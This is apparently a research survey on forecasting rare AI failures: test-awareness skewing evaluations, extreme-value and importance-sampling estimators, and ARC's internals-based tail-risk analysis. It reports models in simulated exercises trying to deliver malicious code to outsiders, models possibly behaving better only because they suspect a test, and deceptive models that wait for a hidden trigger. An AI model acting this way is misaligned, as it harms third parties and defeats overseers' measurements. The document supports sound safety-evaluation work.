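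A tester should not dismiss an attack just because the model called its target simulated. Models sometimes say this in real use too. Järviniemi and colleagues cite a figure of 0.76% for OpenAI's internal traffic. At that rate, a model with a million uses a day would mistake real surroundings for a simulation about 7,600 times a day.

### Better behaved or more suspicious?

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises to see how often the models would try to plant malicious code on an outsider. The researchers recorded how often each model stated that the results of its actions were fabricated.

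| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Stated that results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | under 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | under 10% |

Awareness of being tested could bias these figures in either direction. A model that thinks its environment isn't real may attack more readily than it would on the real internet, so GPT-6 Astra's 32% could be too high. A model that suspects a test of its alignment may hold back, so the figures for the newer Claude models could be too low. Those models raised that suspicion far more often than Mythos 5, which raised it in only 2% of runs.

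According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may be part of the reason the newer models attacked less. AISI cannot rule out that they were cautious because they recognised the test. The models' stated reasons for holding back provide some support for Anthropic's explanation. Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 mostly said that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, whereas Mythos 5 mostly cited practical obstacles. But a model that suspects an alignment test might give the same reasons as the newer models.

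A rough calculation shows how much suspicion AISI's explanation requires. Suppose Mythos 5.1 is no better aligned than Mythos 5 and would attack in 60% of runs if it suspected nothing. Suppose also that it never attacks when it suspects a test. If its suspicion is unrelated to whether it would otherwise attack, it would have to suspect a test in 99.5% of runs for its attack rate to drop to 0.3%. If it is suspicious only in the runs where it would otherwise attack, about 60% is enough. To settle the disagreement, researchers therefore need to know both how often the model suspects a test and whether it is more suspicious in the runs where it has most reason to attack.

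A model that suspects a test is not necessarily being deceptive. In these exercises its suspicion is correct, and if it says so openly, it is hardly hiding anything. According to *Deployment awareness matters more than evaluation awareness*, even a well-aligned model may have trouble taking a scenario seriously once it knows the scenario is invented, and its behaviour then becomes a kind of role-play. A failure by a suspicious model is still evidence that the model can behave that way, although it may do so less often in real use. Good behaviour by a suspicious model is weaker evidence of good alignment, because the model may be behaving well only out of caution about the test.

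*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* recommends making tests more like deployment and limiting what models learn about evaluations during training. Developers can also build tests from real traffic. In *Deployment simulation*, OpenAI considers such tests free of this problem. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that awareness depended on whether the task was plausible, not on how realistic the scenario was. Someone inventing a test might therefore gain more by choosing a job that people would really give to an AI agent than by adding detail to a fake company.

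## Can the worst inputs be forecast from a small sample?

Even if a model behaves the same in tests as in real use, a developer who tests 1,000 queries can't observe the worst of the 100,000 that users will send. In February 2025, Jones and colleagues published a method for estimating how bad that worst query will be from how close the test queries came to causing a failure.

### From pass or fail to a score

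A single refusal doesn't show how close a query came to causing a failure, so the method replaces pass or fail with the query's elicitation probability, *p*. When the failure is one exact sentence, the evaluator can calculate *p* from the probabilities the model gives to each word. For a broader failure, such as any useful instructions, the evaluator has to sample many answers and count, although Angell and colleagues offer a cheaper estimate. The forecast then takes four steps:

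1. Convert each *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*), using natural logarithms.
2. Take the ten highest scores and give each a rank frequency. In a sample of 1,000 queries, the highest score represents about one query in 1,000 and the tenth highest about one in 100.
3. Fit a straight line, log(rank frequency) = *a* × score + *b*.
4. Extend the line to a frequency of one in *n*, where *n* is the expected number of deployment queries, and convert the score back to a probability.

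Suppose the one-in-100 query has a *p* of 0.000001 and the one-in-1,000 query has a *p* of 0.0001. A real forecast would use all ten scores, but two are enough to draw a line.

| Rarity of the query | Score | Elicitation probability | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.63 | 0.0001% | measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | −2.22 | 0.01% | measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.81 | 0.2% | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | −1.41 | 1.7% | forecast |
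| 1 in 1 million | −1.00 | 6.5% | forecast |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.21 | 45% | forecast |

Each tenfold increase in rarity adds 0.41 to the score and so divides −log *p* by 1.5. The double logarithm keeps the forecast below 100%. Between the two measured queries, *p* rose 100-fold. If it kept rising 100-fold with each tenfold increase in rarity, it would reach 100% for the one-in-100,000 query and an impossible 10,000% for the one-in-a-million query.

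### Why a straight line?

The line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Just as the average of many independent draws tends towards a bell curve, the highest draw tends, under fairly general conditions, towards one of three shapes, each corresponding to a kind of tail. As Zhou (2026) explains in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, a tail can have a hard upper limit, thin out exponentially, or thin out more slowly, as a power of the score.

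The exponential kind is called the Gumbel case. For a Gumbel distribution with centre *μ* and spread *β*, the share of scores above a high value *x* is close to e^(−(*x* − *μ*)/*β*). The logarithm of that share is close to −(*x* − *μ*)/*β*, which falls linearly with *x*. Each time *x* rises by a fixed amount, queries that score above it become rarer by the same factor.

The theorem doesn't determine which of the three cases applies to elicitation scores. Jones and colleagues argue for the Gumbel case by analogy with training. When developers use more computing power to train a model, the logarithm of its average error falls in a straight line as the logarithm of computing power rises, and trying more queries is also a kind of optimisation. This analogy is a reason to try a straight line, but it doesn't prove that one fits. Even in the Gumbel case, the tail may not be straight over the range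 that matters. A bell curve belongs to this case, but its tail keeps bending, so a straight line fitted to it gives forecasts that are too high.

### Three measures of deployment risk

The line supports forecasts of three quantities, which can differ greatly for the same model.

Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the *n* deployment queries, which is about 1.7% for 100,000 queries in the example. This risk matters most if somebody can find the worst query and repeat it, since 100 attempts at 1.7% each have an 81% chance of at least one success. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) predicts the results of repeated attempts by using a beta distribution for the success probabilities of different queries.

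Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. To estimate it, the evaluator finds where the line crosses the threshold and reads off how rare such queries are. In the example, *p* is above 10% for about one query in 2.6 million and above 50% for about one in 2.4 billion.

Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of the *n* queries once:

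aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

If the line describes all the queries in the example, the aggregate risk for 100,000 of them is about 12%, seven times the worst-query risk. Most of this aggregate risk comes from the many queries that are less dangerous than the worst one.

### Results on models from 2024

Jones and colleagues first tried the method on 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. They had a model write 100,000 queries for each question, then calculated the probability that the tested model would reply to each query with a fixed sentence containing the answer. The tested models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them, all from 2024. The researchers made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and checked them against separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000.

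Of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk. Across all sample sizes, 72% were. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. An unbiased method would be too low about half the time, so fitting a line tends to overestimate the risk.

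| Quantity | Typical error, straight line | Typical error, log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | factor of 47 | factor of 235 |
| Behaviour frequency | factor of 6 | factor of 4,500 |
| Aggregate risk | factor of 19 | factor of 330 |

If 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten and the typical error was a factor of 47, the other 28% probably missed by a factor of well over 1,000 on average. Many of those misses hardly matter in practice, because the probabilities were tiny. The average gap between the forecast and the true worst-query risk was less than two percentage points.

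A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku came closer to real misuse. The researchers sampled 100 or 500 answers to each query and counted any answer that contained a key term, rather than only answers that matched one fixed sentence. Forecasts of the worst-query risk were typically off by only a factor of 1.5. When no test query had a *p* above 50% but a deployment query did, the method predicted this 75% of the time. The 75% figure doesn't show how often the method would raise a false alarm.

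The researchers also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 107 two-option questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. They varied the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), generating 100,000 versions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. The forecast of the highest probability of a misaligned choice was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. The advantage was smaller when no system prompt in the sample had pushed that probability above 50%, which is when a forecast is most useful. In those cases, the error was 0.14 for the forecast and 0.18 for the baseline. The two methods did about equally well on averages over groups of ten questions. A choice between two written options may also be a poor guide to what an agent would do.

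### Later tests

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the method on 85,601 prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of real users' conversations with chatbots. For each of 11 open models from Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 families, they calculated the probability that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word.

For every model, the typical forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At the deployment size where it fell furthest short, the true worst-query risk was between 5 and 246 times the forecast, depending on the model. Forecasts were not consistently better or worse for larger models. This was a harsh test, because each forecast used only 44 prompts and these figures are for each model's worst deployment size. The underestimates are still a warning, because earlier results had suggested that the method tends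 to overestimate risk.

Whether a forecast is too high or too low can also depend on the size of the sample. Schwarzer and Niekum ran a similar test on one small model, with deployments always ten times as large as the sample. The forecasts were too low on average with 1,000 prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and much too high with 25,000. A developer therefore can't correct the forecast by adding a fixed safety margin learned at one sample size.

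### What ten scores can show

Some of the error would remain even if the tail were perfectly straight. The highest of 1,000 scores corresponds to a one-in-1,000 query only on average, and in any given sample it may be a one-in-300 or a one-in-5,000 query. Schwarzer and Niekum worked out how this affects a line fitted to ten scores.

On average, the forecast is too high. For a deployment 100 times as large as the sample, it matches the worst query expected in a deployment 4.6 times that size. This helps explain why Jones and colleagues' overestimates grew with the length of the forecast.

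The random error is larger than this bias. With a sample of 44 and a deployment of 891, the typical error is as large as the difference in score between one query and another that is 25 times rarer. An error of that size would turn the 1.7% in the worked example into 0.07% or 10%. Schwarzer and Niekum derive a correction that removes the bias, but they show that no forecast of this general type that uses only the top ten scores can reduce the typical error by more than about 30%. Using more scores reduces the random error but brings in less extreme queries, which may not lie on the same line as the most extreme ones.

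Ten scores are also too few to check whether the tail is straight. Statisticians describe a tail's shape with a number that is zero for an exponential tail, positive for a heavier one and negative for one with an upper limit. Estimates of this number can easily go wrong. In Zhou's pilot with 2,000 prompts, disturbing a model's inputs seemed to raise the number by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the difference shrank to 0.009. The pilot used 100 extreme scores, ten times as many as the line does, and passed a standard test of fit.

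Zhou's larger experiment gives the Gumbel assumption some support. After a transformation that removed the upper limit on toxicity scores, the shape numbers for four open models were between −0.18 and 0. This means the tails are exponential or slightly lighter, so a straight-line forecast would be about right or somewhat too high.

### How far the line can reach

Small errors in the shape number matter more as the forecast gets longer. In the worked example, the straight line, which has a shape number of zero, gives the one-in-a-billion query a *p* of 45%. With the same slope at the one-in-1,000 query, *p* would be 95% if the shape number were 0.1 and 8.5% if it were −0.1. By the formula Zhou uses, ten scores would leave a standard error of about 0.3 in the shape number, which is too large to tell these cases apart.

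Other fields face the same sensitivity. *Assessing Extrapolation of Peaks Over Thresholds with Martingale Testing* (2025), a study of climate data, also sets the shape parameter to zero to stabilise its forecasts. *Evaluating probabilities without model risk* (2025) cautions that the theory's guarantees hold only in the limit, and real data may approach that limit slowly.

Jones and colleagues checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude. They expect the method to work for billions of queries, because that is only a little further along the line on their log-log plot. But forecasting from 1,000 test queries to ChatGPT's 2.5 billion prompts a day would mean extrapolating over more than six orders of magnitude. To stay within the factor of 1,000 that the experiments covered, a developer would need elicitation probabilities for 2.5 million queries. That is feasible when one calculation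 gives *p*, but takes a lot of compute when each *p* requires hundreds of sampled answers.

### Different queries

The forecast also requires that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, which is the strongest form of the linking assumption. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing the sample from past use or a small public trial, but acknowledge that attackers adapt and users find new applications.

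Even if the test queries closely match the deployment queries overall, the forecast can be wrong, because it depends on the rarest queries. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by common statistical measures and still have worst queries that are arbitrarily far apart. In their proof, the distributions differ only in a share of 2/*n* of the queries, or about two queries in a deployment of *n*. The choice of prompts matters in practice too. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers, and their estimates varied substantially with the distribution of prompts.

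### A failure mechanism missing from the sample

In a summary of their work, Jones and colleagues compare the method to measuring a lake's temperature at shallow depths and predicting how cold it is further down. Many lakes have a layer where the temperature drops abruptly, and readings taken above that layer would not show it. Forecasts for a language model can fail in the same way if its rarest failures have a different cause from the near-failures in the sample.

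Suppose the model in the worked example also has a trigger, such as an unusual answer format, that appears in one query in 20,000 and always causes the failure. If a share *ε* of queries contains the trigger, then

chance that the sample misses it and deployment meets it = (1 − *ε*)^*m* × [1 − (1 − *ε*)^*n*]

With 1,000 test queries and 100,000 deployment queries, this chance is 94%. The ten highest test scores would then all come from queries without the trigger, and the forecast would be the same as before.

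| | Forecast | Actual value with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, 100,000 queries | 1.7% | 100% |
| Share of queries with *p* above 50% | 1 in 2.4 billion | 1 in 20,000 |
| Aggregate risk, 100,000 queries | 12% | over 99% |

A better curve wouldn't help predict failures that depend on a trigger, because scores on queries without the trigger may contain no information about queries with it. The models that misbehaved only when a prompt mentioned fishing or asked for a Python string failed this way.

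Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model, rather than the forecasting method, so that its worst cases are easier to predict. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small sample and a simulated deployment, and train the model to reduce the gap between the forecast from the sample and the true worst cases in the deployment. On the toxic WildChat prompts, a version of this training designed to change the model as little as possible cut the squared forecast error by a factor of 3.2. It improved the forecast for 33 of 40 sets of prompts held out of training. An earlier version had also made forecasts more accurate, but some of the resulting models answered ordinary questions mostly with asterisks. The researchers tested the method only on the kinds of prompts used in training, so a developer would have to include a trigger in training before the method could make that trigger's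 effects predictable.

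## How can the chance of a rare output be estimated from few samples?

A tail forecast starts from the elicitation probability of each test query. When that probability is small, one answer per query gives almost no information about it. Angell and colleagues found a gap between one answer and 10,000 per request in Llama-3.1-8B and in the four other small models they tested on the same 313 harmful requests.

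| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

None of the requests used a jailbreak, a trick for getting around a model's safety training. With one answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave five harmful answers, so they looked equally safe. After 10,000 answers per request, Llama had failed on about 32 more requests than Qwen.

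A request counts the same whether one of its 10,000 answers was harmful or half of them were, so the percentages for 10,000 answers are not failure rates. The models also chose the most probable next word when giving a single answer but drew words at random when giving 10,000, which may explain part of the gap between the single-answer and 10,000-answer results.

Some of the flagged answers may be the judge's mistakes, as in a red-team search. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, a model that never failed would still get at least one flag on about 63% of requests. The judge did better on Olmo's answers, wrongly flagging at most about one harmless answer in 50,000 if its false alarms were spread evenly over the requests. If it was equally reliable on Llama's answers, most of the 74% reflects real failures.

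### Sampling from a model that fails more often

A tester who counts failures needs about a million answers to a single prompt to estimate a one-in-10,000 chance of failure with a relative standard error of 10%. Importance sampling, which analysts in finance and manufacturing have long used for rare events, can need far fewer. The tester samples from an altered version of the model that fails often, then corrects the estimate for the alteration.

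Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that the original model gives output *x*, and *q*(*x*) the probability that the altered model does. Then

chance of failure = sum over failing outputs of *p*(*x*)

= sum over failing outputs of *q*(*x*) × [*p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)]

The ratio in brackets is the output's weight. The second line is the average score of an output from the altered model if a failing output scores its weight and any other output scores zero. With *n* outputs from the altered model,

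estimate = (total weight of the failing outputs) / *n*

For example, a harmful answer that the original model gives once in a million times and the altered model gives once in 200 has a weight of 0.0002. Suppose a tester samples 500 outputs from the altered model, half of them fail, and the failures have an average weight of 0.0002. The original model's estimated failure rate is then 250 × 0.0002 / 500 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000. At that rate, a tester who sampled 500 outputs from the original model instead would have a 95% chance of seeing no failures.

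The estimate is correct on average as long as the altered model can produce every failure that the original can. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, derive how far a single estimate is likely to stray. Their formula can be rearranged as

(relative standard error)² = (1 − *r* + *v*) / (*r* × *n*)

Here *r* is the share of the altered model's outputs that fail, and *v* measures how unequal the failures' weights are (their variance divided by the square of their average). If half the outputs fail and all the weights are equal, a standard error of 10% takes 100 outputs, 10,000 times fewer than direct sampling needs in the example. If half fail but *v* is 9, the tester needs 1,900 outputs for the same standard error. If *v* is above about 5,000, direct sampling needs fewer outputs.

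Angell and colleagues make their altered model by shifting the original's internal activity while it runs, which requires access to the model's weights but no retraining. A stronger shift causes more failures, but it also makes the outputs less like the original's, so the importance weights become more unequal. They use a tenth of the requests to search automatically for the best compromise. They also blend in some of the original model so that every output it could produce remains possible.

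### Smaller samples and reworded requests

On harmful requests, this method gave roughly the same estimates as 10,000 direct samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate chances of around one in 10,000.

The direct estimates are also rough at that level. One failure in 10,000 answers is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate from about one in 400,000 to one in 1,800. Angell and colleagues also left out requests that had no failures in 10,000 answers. The comparison therefore supports the method down to failure rates of about one in 10,000 but provides little evidence about rarer failures.

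The method also worked on ordinary questions that might lead a model to flatter the user or invent facts. One question was about the mating habits of the Pacific tree octopus, which does not exist. Flattery was rarer than invented facts in both models tested, and importance sampling saved more samples when estimating it.

Estimates that need fewer samples made it practical to study how wording affects the chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword each of 309 requests in 25 ways without trying to trick the tested models. Some rewordings changed the chance by several orders of magnitude. For Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated chance was about one in 8 million when the request was for the "best way to spread xenophobic attitudes" and 28% when it was for the "leading method to encourage xenophobic stances".

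Direct counting could not confirm a figure as low as one in 8 million, and the 28% may be inflated because it is the highest of 25 estimates. But new direct samples confirmed the general pattern. When sampled 100 times on each of 100 requests, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and to 61% of their worst rewordings. For Phi-4, the shares were 5% and 31%. A tester who tries only one wording of each request can therefore miss most of the requests on which a model will fail.

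Estimates for many queries can also help predict the worst of the queries still to come. If future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, then

chance that at least one of *n* new queries exceeds a threshold = 1 − (share of test queries at or below it)ⁿ

If one test query in 1,000 has an elicitation probability above 50%, there is a 63% chance that 1,000 new queries will include at least one such query. Angell and colleagues used 30% of their 7,725 reworded queries to predict the worst of the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. However, they split the queries at random, so rewordings of the same request usually appeared on both sides, and the experiment did not test the predictions on new requests. This formula also gives zero probability to a query worse than the worst one tested, unlike a forecast based on extreme value theory.

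### Continuing the most worrying answers

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, by Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), leaves the model unchanged and concentrates sampling on partial answers that look likely to end in failure. Biophysicists developed the technique to simulate how proteins bind to one another.

Suppose a tester starts 100 answers, each with a weight of 0.01, and pauses them after a few words. Ninety-eight look harmless and two look worrying. The tester discards some of the harmless ones and copies the worrying ones until there are 50 of each, but keeps each group's total weight the same. Each harmless answer now has a weight of 0.98/50 = 0.0196, and each worrying one 0.02/50 = 0.0004. If five of the worrying answers end in failure and none of the harmless ones do, the estimated chance of failure is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.002. Because the original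 model writes every word, poor sorting makes the estimate less precise but still correct on average.

Liu and colleagues tested this on TinyStories-33M, a tiny model trained on children's stories. One prompt about a girl and a mysterious cabinet led to a toxic story about once in 81,000 attempts. The best version of the method was 2.2 times as efficient as direct sampling, while a version that sorted answers at random was less than a fifth as efficient. Even the best version was imprecise. Its estimates from runs of 14,336 samples had a standard deviation larger than the rate itself. But only about 3% of those runs found no toxic story, while 84% of direct sampling runs of the same size would be expected to find none. When Liu and colleagues applied Angell and colleagues' method to the same prompt, its estimates varied more than those from direct sampling would have.

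On harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, the weighted ensemble's average estimates for three kinds of harm were off by 14% to 26%, compared with 31% to 129% for Angell and colleagues' method. This is a weak test for rare failures because the true rates were 0.25% to 3.8%. Direct sampling with the same number of answers would probably have done about as well.

The weighted ensemble has a clearer advantage when the definition of harm changes after sampling. Liu and colleagues lowered the threshold for toxicity so that nearly seven times as many stories counted as toxic, then reused their old samples. The estimate from Angell and colleagues' method was 58% too low, because its altered model had concentrated on stories that met the old definition. The weighted-ensemble estimates were within about 14% of the true rate.

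### Reaching one in a billion

Yang and colleagues' method, iterative unalignment, trains a copy of the model to produce the failure more often and penalises it for differing too much from the original. Training requires a signal that tends to rise as the failure becomes more likely, but no examples of the failure.

Most of the 319 events the researchers studied were appearances of a particular word or word fragment in a short generated text. They chose such events because a model's next-word probabilities give the true rate accurately, even for a word that appears once in a billion texts. For events with chances between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, about 1,100 samples brought 95% of estimates within a factor of ten of the true rate. Direct sampling would have needed about 92 million. Training used another 38,400 samples per event, but the total computation was still less than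 1/800 as much as direct sampling would have needed.

For less rare events, the training takes more compute than it saves. When the event was three words appearing in a set order, direct sampling took less compute at a rate of one in 10,000, but iterative unalignment took slightly less at one in 33,000.

Words are also an unusually easy target, because the word's probability can serve as the training signal. There is no equally direct signal for a failure such as an agent deleting important data. Yang and colleagues suggest training towards a step that the failure requires, such as issuing the delete command. In a preliminary experiment, the estimates became less accurate as the training signal matched the event less closely.

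### Extending a line from a less safe model

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, by Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), uses two versions of a model, one from before safety training and one from after it. The difference between them defines a scale, which the researchers follow back past the earlier version until failures are common. They measure the failure rate at that point and how quickly it changes along the scale, then extend a straight line:

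log(failure rate of the real model) = log(measured rate) − distance × slope

In the main example, 124 of 1,024 outputs failed at a point 5.5 steps from the safety-trained model. With an illustrative slope of 1.6 per step, the safety-trained model's failure rate would be about 1.8 in 100,000. If the true slope were 10% lower, the rate would be 4.4 in 100,000, more than double the first estimate.

The team tested ALE on short pieces of code written by Qwen3-8B. In one task, the model had to write code that compared two secret tokens, and it failed if it used an ordinary comparison, whose running time can leak information about the secret. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate from a direct count. The two largest misses were an estimate eight times too low and one five times too high. Judging a batch of 1,024 outputs replaced a direct count that could require judging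 hundreds of thousands.

Dorman and colleagues adapted a method from statistical physics. A program cuts a finished text at a random point, has the model rewrite everything after the cut, and accepts or rejects the new version by a rule that favours the rare property. It repeats this thousands of times, varying how strongly the rule favours that property, and combines the results. They used the method to study stories that were unusually hard to read or unusually improbable, not harmful ones.

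When Yang and colleagues applied this method to their word events, its estimate was almost exact for an event with a rate of 6.2 in 10,000. It never produced the target word for three events with rates of 1.8 in a million or lower, probably because rewriting the end of a text rarely leads to such an isolated outcome. They used the same settings for every event, so the method might do better if tuned to each one.

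| Method | Models | What counted as a failure | Lowest rate checked | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered internal activity (Angell and colleagues) | Five models, including Llama-3.1-8B | Harmful answers, flattery, invented facts | About 1 in 10,000 | 10 to 20 times fewer samples |
| Weighted ensemble (Liu and colleagues) | TinyStories-33M, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B | Toxic stories, harmful answers | About 1 in 81,000 | Up to 2.2 times as efficient on the cabinet story |
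| Iterative unalignment (Yang and colleagues) | GPT-2 Small (120 million parameters), Gemma-2 (2.6 billion) | Particular words, profanity | About 1 in a billion | Over 800 times less computing for very rare words |
| ALE (Reichherzer and colleagues) | Qwen3-8B | Insecure code | A few in 100,000 | 37 of 41 estimates within a factor of three |
| Statistical physics (Dorman and colleagues) | TinyStories-8M; GPT-2 Small in Yang and colleagues' test | Hard-to-read or improbable text; particular words | About 1 in 87,000 | No target words found at 1.8 in a million or below |

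The savings in the table aren't directly comparable, because the studies measured different failures and required different levels of accuracy.

### Failures the altered model seldom produces

Importance sampling can give a badly wrong estimate when the altered model fails in different ways from the original. Suppose the original model fails by route A once in 100,000 answers and by route B nine times in 100,000, for a total of one in 10,000. The altered model takes route A in half its answers but route B only once in 100,000. A sample of 500 will contain no route-B failure 99.5% of the time. Every failure in such a sample will have the same weight, so the estimate will look precise but be about a tenth of the true rate. If a route-B failure appears, its weight of 9 will raise the estimate to about 180 times the true rate.

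Reichherzer and colleagues found that importance sampling produced both underestimates and overestimates on their coding tasks. In one task, a direct count found 21 failures, a rate of 1.2 in 10,000. None of those failing programs appeared among the altered model's failures, and the importance-sampling estimate was about 77 times too low. Its 95% interval ran from 0.8% to 2% of the true rate, so the interval gave no sign of the error. In another task, one rare failure with a large weight made the estimate 11 times too high. When the altered model reproduced nearly all the original's kinds of failure, importance sampling was usually more accurate than ALE's straight line.

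A tester can't measure this overlap without a direct count, which would make the estimate unnecessary. But a tester can partly check the importance-sampling estimate by comparing it with the straight-line estimate from the same outputs. In the task with 21 failures, the two differed a hundredfold, which would have alerted a tester to a problem. Similar estimates can still both be wrong. In another task, they differed only threefold, but were too low by factors of 8 and 24.

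### When the judge errs more often than the model fails

The judge's false alarms can outnumber real failures when failures are rare, and importance sampling does not correct for these errors. With enough samples, the estimate approaches the chance that the judge flags an output from the original model, rightly or wrongly.

In a small sample, a single false alarm can distort the estimate far more. In the earlier example, half of the altered model's 500 outputs failed, with an average weight of 0.0002. The harmless outputs have an average weight of about 2, because the altered model produces them only half as often as the original does. One false alarm would typically add 2/500, or 0.004, and raise the estimate from one in 10,000 to about one in 240. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless output in 10,000, about 2.5% of such samples will contain a false alarm.

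Reviewers who check a random sample of flagged outputs would probably miss the mistake, since 250 of the 251 flags are correct. They should start with the flagged outputs that have the largest weights.

Angell and colleagues acknowledge that their judges make mistakes but don't report how often. Most of the evidence on very low rates comes from studies that don't need a judge, because a program can check whether a word appears or whether code passes a security test. None of the five studies checked a one-in-a-million estimate for a harm that takes judgement to recognise.

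### From single answers to agents

Longer outputs make importance sampling harder, because an output's weight is the product of one ratio for each token, a word or piece of a word. Suppose the original model gives each token in a failing output a probability 1% higher than the altered model does. The weight is then 1.6 for an output of 50 tokens and about 21,000 for one of 1,000 tokens. For 10,000 tokens, which an agent can easily produce in one task, the weight has 44 digits.

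Yang and colleagues used texts of at most 50 tokens. Angell and colleagues tested only single answers from models that do not reason before answering. They show how to extend their formula to conversations, but the tester would need a program to play the user, and the estimate would be valid only for users who behave like that program. Testing an agent would also require simulated websites, files and coworkers.

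The weighted ensemble avoids the growing ratios because it never alters the model. But to use it on an agent, a tester would have to recognise early which half-finished tasks were likely to go wrong. Copying one of those tasks would also require copying every file and service the agent had changed.

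## Can analysis of a model's internals find failures that no test has triggered?

Importance sampling and related methods have to produce some failures before they can estimate how often failures happen. Another approach is to use the network's internals to calculate what it would do across a whole range of inputs at once. A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which turns one long list of numbers, called activations, into another. Anyone who has the model's weights can read the activations for a given input and work out how each layer transforms activations in general.

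### Following a distribution through the network

One proposal comes from the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*. The center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, starts with a model and a catastrophe detector, a second network that reads the model's output and returns 1 for a catastrophe and 0 for anything else. Joined together, the two form one larger network. The analyst then takes four steps:

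1. Describe the distribution of inputs mathematically.
2. Calculate, approximately, the distribution of activations that these inputs produce in the first layer.
3. Repeat the calculation for each later layer, starting from the result for the layer before.
4. Read off the probability that the final output is 1.

The simplest version treats the activations in each layer as following a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) in many dimensions, so the analyst tracks only their averages and how each pair varies together. It runs no individual inputs through the network, so the estimate can be above zero even if nobody has found an input that causes a catastrophe.

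In ARC's example, the detector flags an action only if it is "too large" in 20 specific directions at once. For each direction, the analyst finds a feature (a pattern of activations) that would push the action in that direction. Each feature is active on one input in 100. If the features are independent, the chance that all 20 are active on the same input is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰.

That answer depends almost entirely on assuming that the features are independent. Suppose one input in 10,000 comes from an unusual context in which each feature is active 90% of the time. The features are otherwise independent, and each is still active for 1% of inputs overall.

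| How the 20 features are related | Chance that all 20 are active |
|---|---|
| Independent | 10⁻⁴⁰ |
| Independent except in the unusual context | about 1 in 82,000 |
| Always active together | 1 in 100 |
| Two of them never active together | 0 |

The unusual context raises the probability by 35 orders of magnitude, but the correlation between any two of the 20 features is only 0.008. An analyst would need about 60,000 inputs to distinguish a single pair's correlation from zero. A Gaussian model fitted to the same averages and pairwise correlations would still give a probability below one in a billion billion of all 20 features occurring together.

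Some correlations come from the network's weights, where analysis could in principle find them, and others come from the people who use the system. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a later account of the programme, accepts that nobody can tell from a network how often people ask for homework help instead of relationship advice. ARC would learn such facts from samples of real inputs and use mechanical analysis only for the model. A correlation that appears only in rare contexts may be missing from those samples too.

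### Would a deceptive model give itself away?

ARC hopes to detect models that behave well in training so that they can cause harm later. It argues that even a model that is excellent at recognising training will probably mistake training for deployment occasionally and act too early. A harmless model has almost no chance of doing the same, because a catastrophic action is too complex to happen by accident. The two models should therefore have very different probabilities of catastrophe, even if both behave perfectly in every test.

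A deceptive model might misbehave on one in a billion inputs. Three million tests would have a 0.3% chance of catching it. If a harmless model's probability of misbehaving is 10⁻⁴⁰, an estimate based on the models' internals could be wrong by a factor of a million in either direction and still distinguish the two models.

The argument fails if the model misbehaves only after a signal that testers cannot produce. ARC's example is the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that the model expects someone to solve one day. Any input distribution that testers can describe will give the solution a probability close to zero, so the estimate will also be close to zero.

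The detector may also be flawed. If it cannot recognise some kinds of catastrophe, and the model can identify which ones, the model can cause one of them without raising the estimate. False alarms could also hide the difference between the two models, because they can easily outnumber failures as rare as one in a billion. ARC does not yet know how to build a detector without these weaknesses, though it expects estimation to be the harder problem.

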